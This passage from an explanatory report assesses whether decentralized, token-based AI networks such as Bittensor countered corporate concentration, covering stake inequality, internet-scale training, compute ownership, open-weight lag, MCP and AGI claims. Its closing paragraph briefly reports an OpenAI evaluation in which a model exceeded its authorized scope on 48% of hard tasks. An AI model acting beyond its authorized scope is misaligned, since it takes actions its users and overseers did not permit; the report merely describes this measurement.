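| Four wallets with 70, 10, 10 and 10 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Four wallets with 25 each, plus 96 empty wallets | 0.96 | 0.25 |

The last row is the closest to Bittensor, whose subnets had an average Gini coefficient of 0.98 for stake, which is extreme, but an average HHI of only 0.14. By the antitrust cutoffs that Lui and Sun cite, anything under 0.15 counts as unconcentrated. Seven equal holders would produce an HHI of 0.14. So no single holder controlled a typical subnet, but a small group could, while thousands of other wallets had almost no influence.

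Some of this inequality is harmless. Miners are paid for work and may hold little stake, so counting them with the validators exaggerates the imbalance. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a lower median of 66% of the stake. A large validator may also represent many small holders who have lent it their stake, though the study leaves the movement of these loans to future work. But one person can own several wallets, so the true concentration could be higher.

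Rewards were less concentrated than stake, with the top 1% collecting a median of 24%, but they followed stake more closely than performance. The correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95 for validators and 0.50 to 0.80 for miners, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together exactly. The correlation between performance and reward was about 0.50 for validators and 0.10 to 0.30 for miners.

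A miner's performance score reflects the validators' trust in its work, and a validator's reflects agreement with the other validators, so neither is an independent measure of quality. A better test would compare the payments with outsiders' grades of the miners' output. The low figure for miners is still a bad sign for a market that is supposed to reward good AI, because payment only loosely followed even the network's own scores.

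Concentration seems to fall as subnets grow and age. Subnets with more wallets had a lower HHI (a correlation of −0.67), as did older ones (−0.59), and the index leveled off near 0.08 after about six months. That is equivalent to roughly 12 equal holders, which is better than seven but still far from a worldwide community. In some subnets with 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, fewer than 1% of the wallets still held control.

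Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile. In their tests, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to around 20%. But a rich holder could get around the cap by splitting a fortune among many wallets. Goertzel's plan to keep a few parties from taking control has the same weakness on any network where one owner can hold several wallets undetected.

### Bittensor after the redesign

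The study ends the day before 13 February 2025, when Bittensor changed how it divides new TAO among the subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators had decided the split. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) describes the market that replaced this system. Each subnet now has its own token, which investors buy from an automated pool containing that token and TAO. From February to November 2025, a subnet's share of new TAO depended on its token's price. Since November, it has depended on how much TAO investors put into the pool, minus what they take out.

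Anyone with TAO can now influence the division, which is an improvement on a committee of 64. But influence still grows with wealth, and the prices of small subnets' tokens are easy to move. A token's price is the amount of TAO in its pool divided by the amount of the token, and trades keep the product of the two amounts constant. If a pool holds 100 TAO and 1,000 subnet tokens, the price is 0.1 TAO. An investor who spends 10 TAO on the token raises its price by 21%, compared with only about 2% in a pool ten times as large. Under the first version of the rules, the higher price immediately gave the small subnet a bigger share of the new TAO.

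Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, calls this a reinforcing feedback loop, since subnets that attract capital receive more TAO. His study covers investment returns and doesn't settle whether stake is now more evenly spread. It does show that Bittensor had grown to 128 subnets by March 2026, which shared about $1.2 million in new TAO a day. This money comes from creating tokens, which dilutes existing holders, and not from customers. It can pay for a lot of AI work, but like SingularityNET's token sale, it isn't evidence of demand.

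### Training a model over the internet

A decentralized network could try to match a large corporation's processing power by training a single model on computers around the world. The difficulty is the connection between the computers.

In the usual method, every computer or group of computers has a full copy of the model and works on different data. After each step, they average their updates to keep the copies identical. For a model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), an update at two bytes per parameter is 144 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit link in a data center carries that in about 3 seconds. An internet connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would take 3.2 hours. A training run has many thousands of steps.

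The solution is to communicate less. If each participant trains alone for 100 steps before averaging, the 3.2 hours shrink to about two minutes per step. Sending only the most important 1% of each update would cut this to roughly a second. But the copies drift apart between averages and the compression discards information, so the model may learn less from the same data.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) is the best evidence that this drawback is manageable. Its developers trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links on a Bittensor subnet, and anyone could take part. Earlier runs were smaller and admitted only approved participants. An open run needs a way to handle strangers who may send useless or malicious updates.

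| Model | Parameters | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | Anyone |

Covenant-72B did far better than earlier decentralized models and was broadly competitive with models of similar size from ordinary data centers. The comparison is loose, as the paper *Covenant-72B* acknowledges, because the models were trained on different data and different amounts of it. One of the data-center models, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, came out in July 2023, more than two and a half years before Covenant-72B. A token network can therefore train a respectable large model, but this one was years behind the frontier when it appeared.

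Pluralis-8B, the last model in the table, comes from *Agora* (2026), which solves a different problem. Holding a full copy of a large model requires expensive hardware, so Agora splits one model across many machines, letting people contribute with consumer graphics cards. In 40 days, 330 contributors and a small set of operator-owned machines trained the model on 500 billion tokens of text.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token, or about 2.6 × 10²² for this run. An Nvidia H100, a data-center chip from 2022, performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, so about 20 of them could have done the same work in 40 days. The run was an impressive feat of engineering for home computers, but it used a tiny fraction of the computing power a leading laboratory has.

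Splitting the model also means that no participant ever holds all of it, which may matter more than the speed. *Agora* cites an extension that would prevent anyone from extracting the complete model. Contributors could then charge for access to the model without others copying it and giving it away, which would help with the competition from free models that hurt SingularityNET's marketplace. But the public couldn't download the model either, and whoever sets the network's rules would decide who can use it.

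## Did frontier AI concentrate, and what opened it up?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest AI models in December 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks models on an index that combines nine evaluations, including coding, scientific research and office work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third, with 60 points, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

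Montes and Goertzel don't name the members of the oligopoly in their abstract. A reasonable substitute is The Innovator's 2017 list of companies selling AI over the cloud: IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Only Google is also among today's three leaders. OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory in 2018, and Anthropic didn't exist until 2021. Newcomers did break into the oligopoly, but they are corporations with enormous budgets, and the group at the top is still tiny. According to Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, there are four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through a company's service.

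Amazon and Microsoft now rent computers to the newcomers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers of computing power, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's, so Google supplies a company it competes with. Goertzel saw processing power as part of the oligopoly's strength, and the old members still dominate it.

### Why so few companies can compete

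A frontier laboratory needs a huge number of chips to run experiments, train models and serve customers. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later.

| Laboratory | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Who mostly owns the chips |
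|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its parent company |

Contributors trained the Pluralis-8B model on consumer graphics cards, but about 20 H100s could have done the same work. OpenAI had roughly 87,000 times as many.

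Ownership is even more concentrated than the table suggests. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone has about 25%, or 5 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI calculates that the five companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. This is the clearest evidence that concentration is growing, but the data start too late to show how concentrated ownership was when the paper appeared.

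Much of this computing power has other uses, such as running advertising systems and the projects of other cloud customers. Google's share implies a world total of about 20 million H100 equivalents, of which the five laboratories in the table used about 6 million. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* reaches the same conclusion.

The record power capacity for a single AI data center has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, at about 1,037 megawatts in November, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Colossus 2, which SpaceX owns, follows with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene with 824. These figures are estimates, so the order could be wrong. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 will cost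 around $58 billion at its full planned size of about 1,500 megawatts.

### How the leaders pay for it

SingularityNET raised $36 million in its 2017 token sale. In November 2026, Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 for each of 980 million shares, or about $81 billion, roughly 2,250 times what SingularityNET raised (Anthropic, 2026). It was the largest IPO ever, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Extra shares brought the total to $93.5 billion when the sale closed (Anthropic, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately, so some of Anthropic's suppliers now own more of it.

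The comparison is a little unfair, because SingularityNET was a new venture without a product and Anthropic was a five-year-old company with a leading model. Spending plans are more revealing. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed leases and other deals that commit it to $900 billion of computing power and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. Spending $70 billion in a year works out to $36 million about every four and a half hours.

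A strong model attracts paying customers, whose money helps finance the next model and whose demand persuades investors to provide the rest. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term race between open and closed models therefore depends more on economics than ability. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. At its March 2026 rate of $1.2 million a day, Bittensor would issue about $440 million in new tokens in a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's 2026 commitment.

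But the leading companies' revenue doesn't yet cover what they plan to spend. Ortutay reports that Anthropic is unprofitable under standard accounting rules and will probably run through its cash quickly if it can't raise more. The concentration therefore depends on investors continuing to fund these companies, as well as on customers.

Money and chips alone also don't determine how AI labs rank. Meta's lab used nearly a million H100 equivalents and still isn't among the top three. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100 equivalents. That is fewer than Anthropic alone was using, although the figure excludes smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. Chinese companies have still done more to open up AI than any token network.

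### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives Meta and four Chinese companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu) as the main examples of companies that release such models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the date its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

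| Open-weight model | Company | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

A lag of two to six months is short, but the table shows no steady decline toward zero. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December because a month had passed without a better open model. Epoch AI found a similar average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete. All three measures may understate the true lag, since laboratories can have stronger models they have not released.

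Open models were much weaker than closed ones a few years ago. SemiAnalysis compared models on a scale where the best result of each period is 100. Meta's Llama-2-70B, from 2023, scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5.

The strongest evidence that open models have not caught up comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which revised its index in October so that 60% of it relies on private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were still a week from release, scored 46 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, and the best models that people could already download scored 32. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, which may explain part of the change, but the revision also added harder tasks, so it is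 hard to say how much. Open models are probably close behind on familiar work and further behind on new and difficult work.

### What comes with a download

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it privately and adapt it to a particular language or business, and the company that trained it can't withdraw the copy or raise its price. For a firm that can't afford to build its own AI, this is more useful than a marketplace with a few dozen specialized services.

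The largest models still need expensive hardware. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights occupy 1,100 gigabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 14 of them. Most small firms will rent the model from a hosting company, but they can choose among competing hosts.

Downloading a model also doesn't give users the means to make the next one. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Even with the recipe, users would need the money to train a model. The company alone also decides whether to release anything. Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, but the public had to wait for Moonshot to publish the weights on 4 November.

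Some organizations release their training data and code along with their models. Lambert reserves the term "open source" for models released this way, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Neither model competes with the leading models, but the Swiss one shows that a public body can build AI openly without a corporation or a token.

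Open-weight models weaken the oligopoly's control over access much more than its control over development. They come mostly from large companies, including Amazon, a member of the 2017 group. According to Interconnects, many companies release open models, but adoption is "brutally concentrated" among a few of them.

### Many users, few makers

AI is very widely distributed for a technology that a few companies make. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has around one billion users, so the total including its competitors' customers is more than a billion.

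Low prices also undercut Montes and Goertzel's premise that firms without capital are poorly served. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol. On Artificial Analysis's index, it scores the same as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship from September, at about 15% of the cost per task. A small firm can use AI as capable as the frontier models of a few months ago without training a model or buying chips. The best AI is still expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $26.54 per task on the same index.

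Of the four meanings of democratization that Seger and colleagues distinguish, use has therefore spread the furthest, and customers have little say in the other three. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations before its other subscribers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI chose that order. A billion users can leave for a competitor, which puts pressure on prices, but they have no vote on what OpenAI builds or releases.

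### Standards for AI agents

Montes and Goertzel were right that AI lacked common standards. The industry has since created some without using a blockchain. The most important is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A developer writes a small program, called a server, that describes what a tool or database can do. Any AI application that follows the protocol can then read the description and use the tool.

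Connecting 10 AI applications to 1,000 tools one pair at a time would take 10,000 separate pieces of software. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 1,010. Companies that compete on models can all benefit from the reduced work, so they didn't need a neutral ledger to bring them together.

Model Context Protocol (2025) reported over 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits and 10,000 active servers after one year. The download count overstates the number of developers because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Support in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot is better evidence that the protocol has become a common standard.

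Anthropic no longer owns MCP. In December 2025 it donated the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Block and OpenAI contributed projects of their own (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). According to DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*, the top-tier members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Another 97 members joined later.

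Goertzel's Linux precedent holds up quite well here, since a free standard under the Linux Foundation now connects much of the industry. But the oligopoly wrote the standard and pays for a role in governing it. Large companies share control, which protects each of them from the others. Independent developers have the right to use the protocol but much less influence over its future.

MCP mostly connects a model to tools, whereas Goertzel wanted AIs to hire one another. Agents now pay for services on blockchains, but the payments Ramji and colleagues counted averaged only about $39,000 a day, compared with about $137 million a day for OpenAI's 2026 computing budget. The service an agent pays for may also be an ordinary database rather than another AI. Agents are buying things, much as SingularityNET expected, but there is little evidence yet of independent AIs subcontracting to each other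 on a large scale.

### Where general ability came from

Montes and Goertzel expected coordination among many AIs to help bring about AGI. So far, the broadest abilities have come from large models, each trained by one company. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as one model for software engineering, science, web browsing and professional work.

In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of this model that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) checked these statements against the tests researchers have proposed. Goertzel has chaired the society, so it isn't a disinterested judge of a rival approach, but its assessment is careful. Neither man had given a definition or a threshold, and the society points out that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

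The collected results are impressive. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. GPT-6 Astra has no direct results on many other proposed tests, including some for physical skills.

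Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition. There is a strong case that it does under Goertzel's 2014 definition, which requires broad generalization. How it was built is much clearer, since one company trained the model and no market of independent AIs supplied its parts.

Coordination has still proved useful. AI companies now run teams of agents, as Goertzel had conceded they could, with one agent dividing up a job among the others. This resembles Goertzel's cancer analysis example, except that the agents are usually copies of one company's models and don't need to pay each other. Each agent is also already a general model, so its general ability doesn't depend on the team.

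Artificial Analysis' October results are a better argument for a network, because no model led all nine evaluations. Six models from five companies shared the first places, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best at one of the coding tests. A service that sent each task to the strongest model would therefore beat any single model. This supports combining different AIs, but a programmer can build such a service with five ordinary customer accounts.

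The AGI Society argues that an ability spread over several systems doesn't necessarily belong to any one of them. OpenAI, for example, reported that a stronger internal model produced its proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it. To show that its members' cooperation produced something general, a decentralized network would have to take the tests as a whole, with its members choosing and instructing one another. No such network seems to have published results of this kind.

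Montes and Goertzel also expected the AGI to be beneficial. In one relevant test, OpenAI measured whether models exceed their authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is encouraging, but the test covers one kind of misbehavior, and OpenAI designed it. The result also doesn't show who gains from the technology, which was the paper's main worry about corporate control.
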